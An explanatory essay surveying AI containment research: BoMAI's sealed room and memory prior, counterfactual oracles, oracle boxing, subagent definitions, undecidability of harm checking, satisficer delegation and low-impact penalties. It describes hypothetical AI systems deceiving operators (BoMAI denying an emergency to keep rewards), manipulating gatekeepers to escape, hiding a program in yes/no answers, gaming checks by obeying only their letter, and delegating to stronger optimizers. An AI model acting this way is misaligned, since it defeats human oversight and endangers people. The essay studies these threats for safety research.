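BoMAI maximizes the reward it receives during the period when reward counts, whereas a satisficer accepts any option that reaches its reward threshold. A satisficer in the same room would also have no use for an outside helper, but it might choose an option that happens to create one. BoMAI has a milder form of this problem because it chooses arbitrarily between plans with the same expected reward, so it has no incentive either to change the outside world or to leave it alone.

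### The reward in the computer's memory

The diagram describes the real situation, but BoMAI acts on beliefs it has to learn. It considers many world-models, which are programs that predict its next observation and reward from the history so far and its next action. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans to maximize reward according to that model.

Two models of the reward can fit the evidence equally well. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, these have always been the same. But the two models lead to different behavior. If BoMAI believed that the reward was the stored number, it could gain by getting the operator to start some process after leaving that later changed the record of the episode, so it would again have a use for an outside helper, despite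 the door.

Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behavior. BoMAI can't use evidence to choose between the two models, so its choice depends on the prior, the probability it gives each model before it has seen anything.

They build the prior around memory. While an episode is running, a world-model may use only ℓ cells of working memory to predict rewards. Between episodes it may use as much as it likes, which gives it a chance to work out what has happened in the outside world. Its prior probability is proportional to

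β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1.

With β = ½, a model that needs 20 more cells than a rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's probability, if the two are otherwise alike. That ratio stays the same as long as they make the same predictions.

A model that bases reward on the operator's number can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and track only the room. If a model instead bases reward on the stored number, it also has to track how an action's effects go out of the door, through the world and back to the computer. This should take more memory, so the penalty should rule that model out.

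The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), measures memory differently, as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of internal states a program has. It counts states because a program can also hold information in them. Doubling the number of states adds the equivalent of one memory cell, so a program with 1,024 states counts as having ten extra cells.

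### The Eventual Benignity theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something real that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. The number the operator types meets this condition, but the number stored in memory does not if outside events can alter the memory.

Their safety result needs the Space Requirements Assumption: any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. Given this, they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

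lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onward, every model BoMAI picks is benign) = 1

Designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. With enough experience, the model that BoMAI picks becomes as accurate as one wishes. With a severe enough penalty, it also probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. The proof assumes that an accurate model that was not benign would need more memory than that, so the chosen model must be benign.

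The theorem doesn't give the episode at which this happens, or a value of β that would be small enough. It also depends heavily on the assumption, for which there is only a little evidence. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning and, in each, found the smallest neural network that performed above the median, measuring size by the width of the widest hidden layer. An environment with two variables needed 20 units, while two with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. But one with three variables needed only 8, and the two with 24 variables differed by a factor of four. These networks had also learned to choose good actions, which doesn't require a full model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be much closer to the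 case of a room and the world around it.

They also prove that BoMAI would be capable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. BoMAI needs the mentor less over time, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

This requires the true environment to be among the models that BoMAI considers. Nobody knows which model that is, so the set has to be enormous, for example every computable function. BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives, and find the best of all possible plans. With only two possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions, or about 10³⁰. Nobody can run such an algorithm. Cohen and colleagues offer it as theory and hope that designers of practical systems will borrow its safety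 features. The door and the episodes would be fairly easy to borrow, but the memory penalty would be harder, because a trained neural network doesn't choose from a list of separate world-models whose memory use someone can measure.

### Objections to BoMAI

Cohen posted an earlier version of the proof online in 2019 as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for good criticism. Much of the discussion concerned details that later versions replaced, but several objections apply equally to the published design.

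One objection was about the word "eventually". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a bad model loses probability whenever it leads BoMAI to act on a prediction that turns out wrong, so it can do this only a finite number of times. BoMAI would therefore eventually stop trying to corrupt its memory even without a special prior, because it had tried and failed. A theorem about behavior in the limit doesn't rule out dangerous behavior before then, and it relies on the assumption that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

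Cohen replied that the proof doesn't rely on BoMAI trying dangerous plans and learning from the results. The published paper adds an informal argument about the early period. BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor could teach it this through repetition. It would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. That order is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but much less plausible for a system built on a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode.

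Another commenter raised the problem of reflective stability again, asking whether BoMAI might want to create an agent that makes decisions differently from itself. Cohen replied that BoMAI could do so only by sending the operator a message, and that the operator couldn't build the agent without leaving the room, which would end the episode. He gave much the same answer to the suggestion that BoMAI might arrange for extra copies of itself to run so that more of them received high rewards. Both replies are sound as long as the environment stays sealed.

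One commenter also disagreed with Cohen about what makes the design safe, arguing that BoMAI will take the easiest route to full reward, which is probably to manipulate the operator, so it never has to try anything harder. An operator who is harder to manipulate would then make the system less safe, because breaching the room might become the easier option. Cohen argued that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals in the outside world, and that it lacks such goals if and only if the room is secure.

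Cohen's answer fits the design better, but it means that BoMAI's lack of incentive to act on the outside world depends on the sealed environment and is not an independent barrier. If BoMAI could get a message out during an episode, outside help could arrive in time to affect its reward, so it would have a reason to send one. A single leak would defeat both protections, which layered sandboxes are designed to prevent.

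### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes the incentive without shutting anyone in a room. The operators ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes down an answer, o. Usually the system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

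R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure (E) happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an expected score of −4, while an answer of 7 has an expected score of −5.

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased unread, so it gives its best estimate of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, which works only if someone reads it, because the reward is then 0. The answer can therefore be as long as the operators like, unlike that of a low-bandwidth oracle. A maximizer also has no choice of answer, since one estimate has a higher expected score than all others. A satisficer that accepted any expected score within 0.01 of the best on erased answers could move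 its estimate by up to 0.1 in either direction. To two decimal places, that allows about 21 answers, enough to encode 4 bits of other information.

The design restricts the questions instead of the answers. The automatic system must be able to score an answer that nobody has seen. For example, operators who ask whether a medical treatment works must be prepared to have it tested after an erasure. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could predict that people would read the second one's answer, and its own estimate would no longer describe a world without a prediction. The scoring system must also resist manipulation, because it determines the reward. Training is slow because the oracle learns only from erasures. If 1% of answers are erased, it learns from one question in a hundred.

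Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea in their artificial market of 26 companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, as before. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erasures.

The oracle's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For the most profitable company, a fully trained oracle predicts 25, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 17.5 + 15 = 32.5. By the same arithmetic, the mean squared error over all 26 companies settles at about 19. More training can't reduce it, because the network already correctly predicts what profits would be if no one read its predictions.

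### Answers that are unsafe to act on

An oracle that gains nothing by influencing the outside world can still give an answer that does harm when people use it, which is a larger problem than an error in a profit forecast. Suppose the operators ask a counterfactual oracle to predict the text of next year's most important paper on machine learning, and the paper describes how to build a stronger optimizer. The oracle's reward depends on how accurately it predicts the text, not on whether anyone builds the optimizer, but an accurate prediction gives the operators the instructions a year early.

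BoMAI's answers have a further problem, because its reward depends on what the operator thinks of them inside the room. Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 discussion, imagined asking BoMAI whether a set of symptoms calls for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so will send the operator out of the door and reduce BoMAI's remaining rewards to 0, so BoMAI says no. Ending the rewards when the door opens removes BoMAI's incentive to influence the outside world, but it also creates an incentive to answer falsely. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that the operator can judge without leaving.

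Christiano objected that such a system gives answers that look good to a human instead of answers that are good. Cohen thought operators could work on this by trial and error, because a bad answer from an unambitious agent is not a catastrophe. They could test a proposal outside, come back better informed, and ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its next proposal. Wei Dai replied that BoMAI would choose the counterargument to be convincing too, so the operators would need a counterargument to that, and the number of arguments to check would grow exponentially.

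Trial and error is reasonable for a cancer treatment because researchers can test it in a laboratory before giving it to patients. It is harder to defend for another of Cohen's suggestions, asking BoMAI how to build a safe AGI without BoMAI's limits. If the operators built what it described, they would themselves create a stronger optimizer on the advice of an agent that had earned its reward by being convincing.

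Cohen and colleagues later described two variants that should give more accurate answers. In one, two agents debate a yes-or-no question in front of the operator, one earning a reward for "yes" and the other for "no", and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent tries to "enlighten" the operator, who must predict a real event at the end of the episode. The agent's objective depends on the accuracy of that prediction. If the operator gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that happens, the score is log 0.8, or about −0.22, compared with −0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Both variants might well improve accuracy, but an accurate answer could still be a set of correct instructions for building a dangerous system.

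### Optimizers built inside the box

A sealed environment limits what leaves the computer but doesn't limit the computation inside it. An agent with a hard problem has to divide it into smaller computations, and one of those may be a broad search for a program that works. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, discusses the danger that such a search will find a program that is itself an optimizer with its own goal. The agent may then delegate to a stronger optimizer without intending to, by calling it as a subroutine.

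An optimizer that arises inside BoMAI could undermine the argument from incentives. BoMAI ignores everything after the end of its episode because its designers defined its objective that way, but the inner optimizer may have a longer horizon. If it also cared about the outside world, it would have a reason to seek effects that came after the door opened. BoMAI's lack of incentive would then give no protection, and safety would depend on the wall and on what the operator did with the text.

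In BoMAI, the most likely place for such an optimizer is a world-model. The set of all computable programs includes some that simulate entire worlds with intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants might predict BoMAI's observations accurately until BoMAI relied on their program, then give false predictions when it suited them. Cohen took this possibility seriously enough to award prizes to Wei Dai and Christiano for versions of it. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such programs would dominate the earlier design before it reached its limit, and conceded that this was very high.

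The published version has a different prior, and the Space Requirements Assumption now has to exclude these programs. It is unclear whether it does, because the penalty applies only to memory used during an episode, and simulated inhabitants could do most of their thinking between episodes, when memory is unlimited.

BoMAI's planner is safer in this respect because it compares every possible plan by brute force, without needing shortcuts. A practical version would need them. Cohen said that anyone who introduced shortcuts would have to check whether they broke the safety result, most plausibly by allowing unintended optimizers to arise. This check is difficult for modern neural networks because their internal methods are learned in training rather than written by programmers. The 2026 safety case for Scientist AI tries to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor,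 but it applies to a predictor whose answers, unlike BoMAI's, earn no reward for their effects on people.

How much an inner optimizer matters depends on what leaves the sealed environment. If the output is a page of advice, the inner optimizer may have chosen every word, and the operator can't tell this from reading the page. If the output is a formal mathematical proof, and people learn only that a simple program has checked it, the kind of optimizer that found the proof matters much less.

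## The case that any output people use is an action in the world

Skeptics about restricted action spaces argue that confining an AI system to answering questions changes only how it affects the world. People who ask an oracle AI which drug to test or which project to fund intend to act on the reply, so the reply changes events even if the system has no limbs or network connection. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the general worry that a superintelligence will look for causal paths to its goals other than the ones its designers had in mind.

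### People as the weakest part of the box

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that this limited form of AI might be safer than unrestricted AI but was still potentially dangerous. Their shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the reasons for both conclusions.

Physical control keeps the oracle in a metal cage or a concrete bunker and denies it anything with moving parts. Epistemic control limits the information going in and out, for example by resetting the oracle after each run or allowing it only three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Motivational control is an attempt to give the oracle goals it can best serve by staying in the box and answering truthfully.

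The companion paper expresses the most confidence in physical control, especially in its simplest forms. An oracle might use a blinking light to hack an advanced electronic lock, but it can't kick down a wall without limbs. Denying it access to factories removes many ways to escape.

The people who talk to the oracle are harder to secure. The paper calls social engineering (manipulating people to get one's way) the oracle's most dangerous tool. It cites informal experiments in which a person playing the AI persuaded a gatekeeper to release the AI. Well-meaning gatekeepers are vulnerable too, because the oracle can offer to end poverty or disease as easily as it can offer a bribe.

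An oracle could also gain influence without persuading anyone to release it. It might supply a valuable technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. The second possibility doesn't require deceit, since an oracle could become indispensable just by answering every question well.

Restricting the oracle to three answers slows manipulation, but the content of those answers can still push human development in a particular direction. Spot checks don't prevent this either. The paper suggests asking only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, then checking a random sample of, say, a thousand answers. If all thousand are correct, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every 1,000 answers are wrong. That is good evidence of general reliability, but 10,000 answers could still include almost 30 wrong ones,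 and a single wrong answer might do serious harm. Checking accuracy also won't reveal whether a correct answer is harmful.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still thought oracles worth pursuing, partly because a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That agreement doesn't extend to how the answers are used, because the groups would ask different questions and act on the replies for different ends.

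Motivational control has the most room for improvement, according to the paper, but it brings back the problem that restrictions were supposed to avoid. Even a rule such as "stay in the box" requires a definition of the oracle that covers the physical machine, copies of its code, slightly modified copies, other code that behaves similarly, and any collection of smaller programs that together do what the oracle would do.

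### Nobody has a working definition of a subagent

A rule against delegation needs an even broader definition, because a subagent doesn't have to resemble its maker. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asked whether a corporation, an employee, or a person the AI has seduced counts as a subagent. A thousand pieces of code on different computers might count if they occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. An idea that spread widely enough could turn all of humanity into the AI's subagents.

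The best definition Armstrong found was that subagents are reactive intelligences that can plan. A meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large effect on the future, but capable agents would divert it, making the effect small. One could therefore look for subagents by checking whether something would cancel out large natural events.

Armstrong gave two reasons why this fails as a rule. First, an AI that knows the test can build a subagent that doesn't react in the way the test measures. Second, the result depends on what else exists. Suppose an alien agent on an asteroid will reorganize the solar system if, and only if, it detects no subagent on Earth. The absence of a subagent would then produce the large, purposeful reaction that the test treats as a sign of one.

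Later measures of agency are more precise, but a designer could not easily write any of them into a prohibition. *Agents and Devices* (2018) starts from the observation that any physical system can be described as an agent pursuing goals or as a device responding mechanically to its inputs. The method finds the goal that best explains a system's behavior and the mechanical rule that best explains it, then compares how probable each makes that behavior. If the two descriptions start out equally likely and the behavior is nine times as probable under the agent description, the method gives a probability of 0.9 that the system is an agent.

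If a designer forbade the creation of anything that scores above 0.5, a newly built system's score would be whatever the designer assumed at the start, because the system hasn't done anything yet. A subagent that behaved mechanically at first would score low for as long as it kept doing so. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency also depends on a chosen frame of reference. Two designers could then examine the same system and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

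A whitelist that permits "any action that does not create a subagent" is therefore ambiguous. Under a strict reading, an AI assistant that runs a company's office could not hire an accountant, because that would recruit an employee to serve the assistant's goals. Under a loose reading, it could hire the accountant, but it could also hire an engineer to build an automated trading system that pursues profit much harder than the assistant does.

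A whitelist of concrete outputs avoids this ambiguity, because nobody has to decide what an agent is if the assistant may only name one of 32 applicants. But the engineer may be one of them, and whoever approves the names has to predict what each applicant would do once hired. That can be hard, since the engineer may not have thought of the trading system yet.

### No program can check every program for harm

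Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can, in general, make that prediction for each proposed action and block the harmful ones.

Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that someone has written a function Harm(R, D), which always correctly reports whether running program R on data D would harm humans. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

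1. It runs T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. It performs an action known to harm humans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops. So applying Harm to HaltHarm would determine whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

They apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains at least one explicitly harmful operation. They conclude that perfect containment is impossible and that, even in the best case, a checker will have a small error rate.

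The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must handle every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. In the same way, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. CSER also noted that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subprograms, though its behavior might still be very hard to predict in practice.

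Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but even he accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply, and they accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Their objection to such programs is more about usefulness than logic, because they consider them too limited for the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and climate change.

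### A checker that may answer "unknown"

One of their examples now supports the other side. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all simple computing machines with a given number of internal states. No single method can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021, researchers had identified it only for machines with fewer than five states, and they had not managed to analyze about 40 five-state machines.

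In July 2024 an online collaboration completed a computer-checked proof that settled the five-state case of the Busy Beaver problem. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a list of 181,385,789 machines that records whether each one stops. A five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop. The halting problem remains undecidable in general, but it is solved for the machines on this fixed list.

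*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes the collaboration's deciders, programs that each recognize one type of machine that runs forever. A decider answers "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". Turing's proof rules out a checker that always gives a definite answer and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes answers "unknown" and is right the rest of the time. A whitelist designer can use such a checker by leaving every "unknown" action off the list. HaltHarm would then cause no trouble, because the checker could refuse it.

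This rules out some safe actions that the checker can't recognize as safe. It also requires an exact question, and "does this machine stop?" is far more exact than "will naming this applicant do harm?" The busy beaver result shows that people can sometimes decide every case on a long fixed list, but the cases in that result were tiny machines on blank tapes, with nobody reading the output.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same idea to AI systems. They agree that nobody can certify an arbitrary AI, but show that designers can combine operations from a finite set with proven properties into systems that keep those properties. They also propose a filter in which a "judge" function examines each output and the system replaces any rejected one with an approved default answer. The filter works for any model that is certain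 to stop.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. A second problem arises when the model runs in a loop as an agent. Each step may stop and pass the filter, but the agent as a whole may never stop, and the judge has checked only single outputs. They propose forcing the agent into one of a small number of final states after a limited time. They suggest about 2⁵ states, few enough for human specialists to analyze individually. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 5-bit list also has 2⁵ answers, and in both cases the limit is how much a person can check.

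The published version of their paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Gumbau Mezquita disputes that claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). An exhaustive search can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, but no program can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. If an AI rewrites itself, a certificate for the present version may not cover the next one. Even for a fixed system, the search may take too long to finish. Chess is finite and every position has a correct move, but there are roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to examine.

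Yet Gumbau Mezquita allows an exception to this very broad impossibility argument. The proof about self-modification may not apply if an AI can change itself only through a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, though the AI then gives up some ability to improve.

These theorems also may not cover harm. Many of the arguments rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any nontrivial property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained. Harm, at least, seems to depend on more than inputs and outputs. The same program that harmlessly prints the name of a drug on a test bench could kill someone in a hospital.

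The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues includes an operation that everyone already knows is harmful, and a designer could easily leave it off a whitelist. This weakens the argument from undecidability, but it doesn't make whitelists any safer, because real lists don't mark which entries are harmful. The harmful entry might be "applicant 12" or "fund project 7", and identifying it requires knowledge of people and events that analyzing the program won't supply. The skeptics' case is stronger when it rests on the need for this knowledge than when it rests on the halting problem.

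### The proof against a yes-or-no oracle

A proof sketch posted on an internet forum tries to make that case against even the narrowest output. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page lists it as "A Proof Against Oracle AI", by a user called aiiixiii. It concerns a superintelligent oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no", and runs roughly as follows:

1. The oracle wants to maximize some function of its own.
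2. It answers correctly for long enough to gain people's complete trust.
3. At some point it works out a procedure that would achieve its goal. If the procedure is finite, a string of 0s and 1s can describe it.
4. Each "no" can stand for a 0 and each "yes" for a 1, so the oracle can include the string in its answers.
5. People who trust the oracle act on what it tells them and eventually carry out the procedure.

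The fourth step is sound, for the same reason that a hundred stock picks can encode a sentence. The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, and the sketch gives little support for it. Someone who trusts an oracle believes its answers to the questions they asked, but that doesn't require them to decode the answers into a computer program and run it.

The author suggests that people could recover the string by asking questions such as "is the first bit 1?" A commenter asked why anyone would do that. Another replied that a malicious user could tell the oracle to think of a program for taking over the world, then ask for it one bit at a time. A program of 1,000 bytes would take 8,000 questions, which a short script could ask automatically, so a yes-or-no format provides little protection against a determined user. But the user supplies the harmful aim here, so the example doesn't show that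 an oracle could impose its own aim on people who never wanted such a program.

The first two steps also assume that the oracle keeps the same goal from one question to the next and is willing to wait. Episodic rewards are meant to prevent this. Another commenter suggested planning all the questions in advance and showing no reaction to the answers, so the oracle couldn't use one answer to influence the next question. The oracle could still give false answers where nobody can check them, but it could no longer steer the conversation toward a procedure of its choice.

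A simpler argument against yes-or-no oracles is that people often ask about plans they have already made, so a true answer can lead them to act. This argument doesn't depend on code, patience or a hidden goal. Suppose the directors of a laboratory have designed an automated research system to search for better AI algorithms. They ask the oracle whether the system would work, and whether it would get results faster if it ran overnight without human review. The oracle truthfully answers yes to both questions, and the directors switch the system on. The two answers have led them to start a stronger optimizer, and a filter for false or manipulative answers would not have caught either one.

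This argument is more modest than the proof sketch, because the oracle can only influence plans that people bring to it. An oracle that wanted a particular optimizer built would have to wait for someone to propose it. The protection therefore comes partly from the operators' choice of questions, which a list of permitted answers does not restrict.

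## Whether a bounded agent would look for a way round its limits

The laboratory directors designed and switched on their research system themselves, and the oracle only answered their questions. An agent that looks for ways round its limits would be harder to contain. Whether a bounded agent would do so depends on what else it can do and how it chooses.

### When the menu already has a good enough option

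A satisficer can stop at the first option that reaches its threshold, whereas a maximizer has to keep comparing. On the optimistic view, if the permitted actions include such an option, a satisficer has no need to look for a way round its limits. Designers could therefore set a modest target, check that some safe action reaches it, and expect the agent to work within the restriction. This protection is weaker than BoMAI's because it lasts only while a permitted option is good enough. BoMAI has no incentive to affect the world outside its room, whatever its task.

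Even if a satisficer has no reason to search for a way round its limits, its definition gives it no reason not to. The definition specifies which options the agent accepts, but not how it looks for them or which one it takes. Suppose an agent's goal is to have a lamp on in one minute, its threshold is a 50% chance of success, and it has a switch. Pressing the switch is acceptable. So is spending fifty seconds breaking out of a sandbox and then pressing the switch, or paying a stranger to press it. The agent could even start an optimizer with a different goal, as long as that optimizer needs light. Armstrong's inequality shows that a satisficer can accept a maximizer of its own goal, but the definition allows more than that, because it excludes only plans that are too likely to leave the lamp off.

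What the agent does depends on its search procedure, such as the order in which options come up and the time it has to consider them. Two satisficers with the same utility function and threshold can therefore behave quite differently, whereas one can often work out a maximizer's choice from the problem alone. The optimistic view assumes that the search procedure tries simple, permitted actions first and stops at the first good one. Designers can build an agent that searches this way, but a satisficer won't necessarily do so.

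### A target of nine parcels

The view also assumes that a safe option reaches the threshold. Suppose an agent plans deliveries for a warehouse, its utility is the number of parcels, out of ten, that arrive on time, and its threshold is 9. Its menu has three entries. Two are delivery schedules, with expected utilities of 8.2 and 8.7. The third is a recommendation that the operator build a stronger planner, one that keeps searching for improvements and never settles for good enough. The operator will agree with probability 0.7, and then all ten parcels will arrive on time. Otherwise the operator will use the standard schedule, which delivers eight. The expected utility of the recommendation is

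0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4

so delegation is the only acceptable option. The agent doesn't need a hidden goal or a liking for powerful helpers to choose it.

Now add a third schedule, worth 9.1. Two options reach the threshold, and a tie-breaking rule has to decide between them:

| Menu | Options that reach 9 | Satisficer's choice | Maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules worth 8.2 and 8.7, planner | Planner | Planner | Planner |
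| Schedules worth 8.2, 8.7 and 9.1, planner | Third schedule, planner | Depends on the tie-breaking rule | Planner |
| Schedules worth 8.2 and 8.7 only | None | Undefined | Schedule worth 8.7 |

If the agent takes the first acceptable entry on the list, designers can put the schedules first and it will never reach the planner. If it chooses at random, it recommends the planner half the time, and the chance that it does so at least once in ten days is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If it takes the lowest acceptable value, it picks the third schedule here, but this rule would fail if the operator became more reluctant. With a 0.52 chance of agreement, the recommendation would be worth 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 8 = 9.04. That is still acceptable and is lower than the third schedule's 9.1, so the agent would choose it.

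The first two rows also show how a restriction can backfire. Suppose the designers start with all four entries and then delete the third schedule, perhaps because it involves night driving and they can't check that it is safe. This follows the case for restricted action spaces, but it makes certain a recommendation that previously only might have happened. A shorter menu can therefore increase the incentive to delegate, which depends on the gap between the threshold and the best direct option on the menu. Deleting direct options can only widen that gap.

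The designers could instead delete the recommendation, though they may have trouble recognizing it as one if the entry reads "consult supplier 7". Deleting it leaves the menu in the last row, where nothing reaches 9 and the definition gives no guidance. This does little harm if the list is closed, since the designers can tell the agent to take the best schedule available or to report failure. But if the list has a gap, the agent now has a reason to look for it, which it didn't have when one of the schedules was good enough.

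Lowering the threshold to 8.5 would make the second schedule acceptable and remove the pressure. To choose a suitable threshold, the designers have to know roughly what the safe options can achieve. They may know this for parcels, but are less likely to for a problem nobody has solved before.

### Obeying the letter of a restriction

The pessimistic view is that a capable agent treats a restriction as one more obstacle. *New(ish) AI control ideas*, which Armstrong posted in March 2015, lists the standard replies to AI control proposals, including that adding restrictions encourages the AI to hack them rather than obey them. A commenter thought that people used such replies to dismiss too much, since limiting what an agent can sense and do might greatly increase the time it needs to escape, even if escape remains possible. This is a fair defense of restrictions, but it assumes that the agent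 is already trying to escape.

Armstrong explained the problem a few days later in *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, with the example of a parent who wants a child to play quietly and warns that someone will be checking. The child knows that the parent looks in briefly at midnight. The child could play quietly all evening, but could also pass the check while obeying only the letter of the rule, by making as much noise as possible until 23:59, staying silent for two minutes and then starting again.

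Armstrong noticed that the second child's behavior reveals the rule, because an observer could infer from it that something unusual happens around midnight. If the parent stopped checking, the two minutes of silence would be pointless, but quiet play would still make sense. He tried to turn this into a test for an agent under a restriction R. The agent must not violate R, its behavior and expected utility should stay much the same if R were absent or slightly different, and an observer who studied the agent should find it very hard to work out what R was.

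Armstrong soon added an example that cast doubt on the test. In it, the restriction is that all paperclips must contain gold. An agent could generalize this to "paperclips must have a certain commercial value" and choose gold as the best material, or to "leave the iron unpurified", so that each paperclip contains a few stray atoms of gold. Both generalizations seem to pass the test, but they lead to very different factories. Armstrong told a commenter that the approach seemed wobbly and that he no longer thought it had much potential. The distinction between letter and spirit is still useful for describing the problem, even without a formula.

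The story may apply less to a bounded agent. The child in it wants as much noise as possible, so the rule is always in the way. A child who wanted only an hour of noise, and had already had it in the garden, would have little reason to plan around the midnight check. The two views are therefore less opposed than they look. The optimists assume that the menu has acceptable options to spare, while the pessimists assume that the restriction rules out something the agent needs. A satisficer can move from the first situation to the second when somebody raises its target or deletes a schedule from the menu.

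### Putting the limit in the goal

Armstrong's own conclusion in 2015 was that restricting an AI's behavior looked unpromising, because a smart AI could behave in whatever way would deceive its controllers, and that restricting its motives would be more fruitful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed one way to do this, with the utility function

U = u − μR

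where u is the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The task utility u has an upper bound that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, so a huge gain on the task can never pay for a huge impact.

They measure impact against a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To give that world some probability, the starting signal passes through a connection with a tiny chance of failure. The designers then choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

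R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where X means that the AI is on, ¬X means that it is off, and V is any combination of values that the variables could take. R is the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any such combination.

In the warehouse example, take μ = 10 and suppose that a new schedule changes no probability by more than 0.01. The stronger planner might buy up trucks and outbid other firms for drivers, so recommending it changes one probability by 0.3. The best of the original schedules scores 8.7 − 10 × 0.01 = 8.6, while the recommendation scores 9.4 − 10 × 0.3 = 6.4. An agent that maximizes U therefore chooses the schedule, even though nobody has written a rule against delegation or defined a subagent.

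Real values of μ would be much harder to choose. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and reduce it gradually, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step. A safe value may not exist. If people notice that the AI has acted at all, the news could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, and the penalty would include those effects too.

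Their simplest remedy is to exempt the AI's message, O, from the penalty:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

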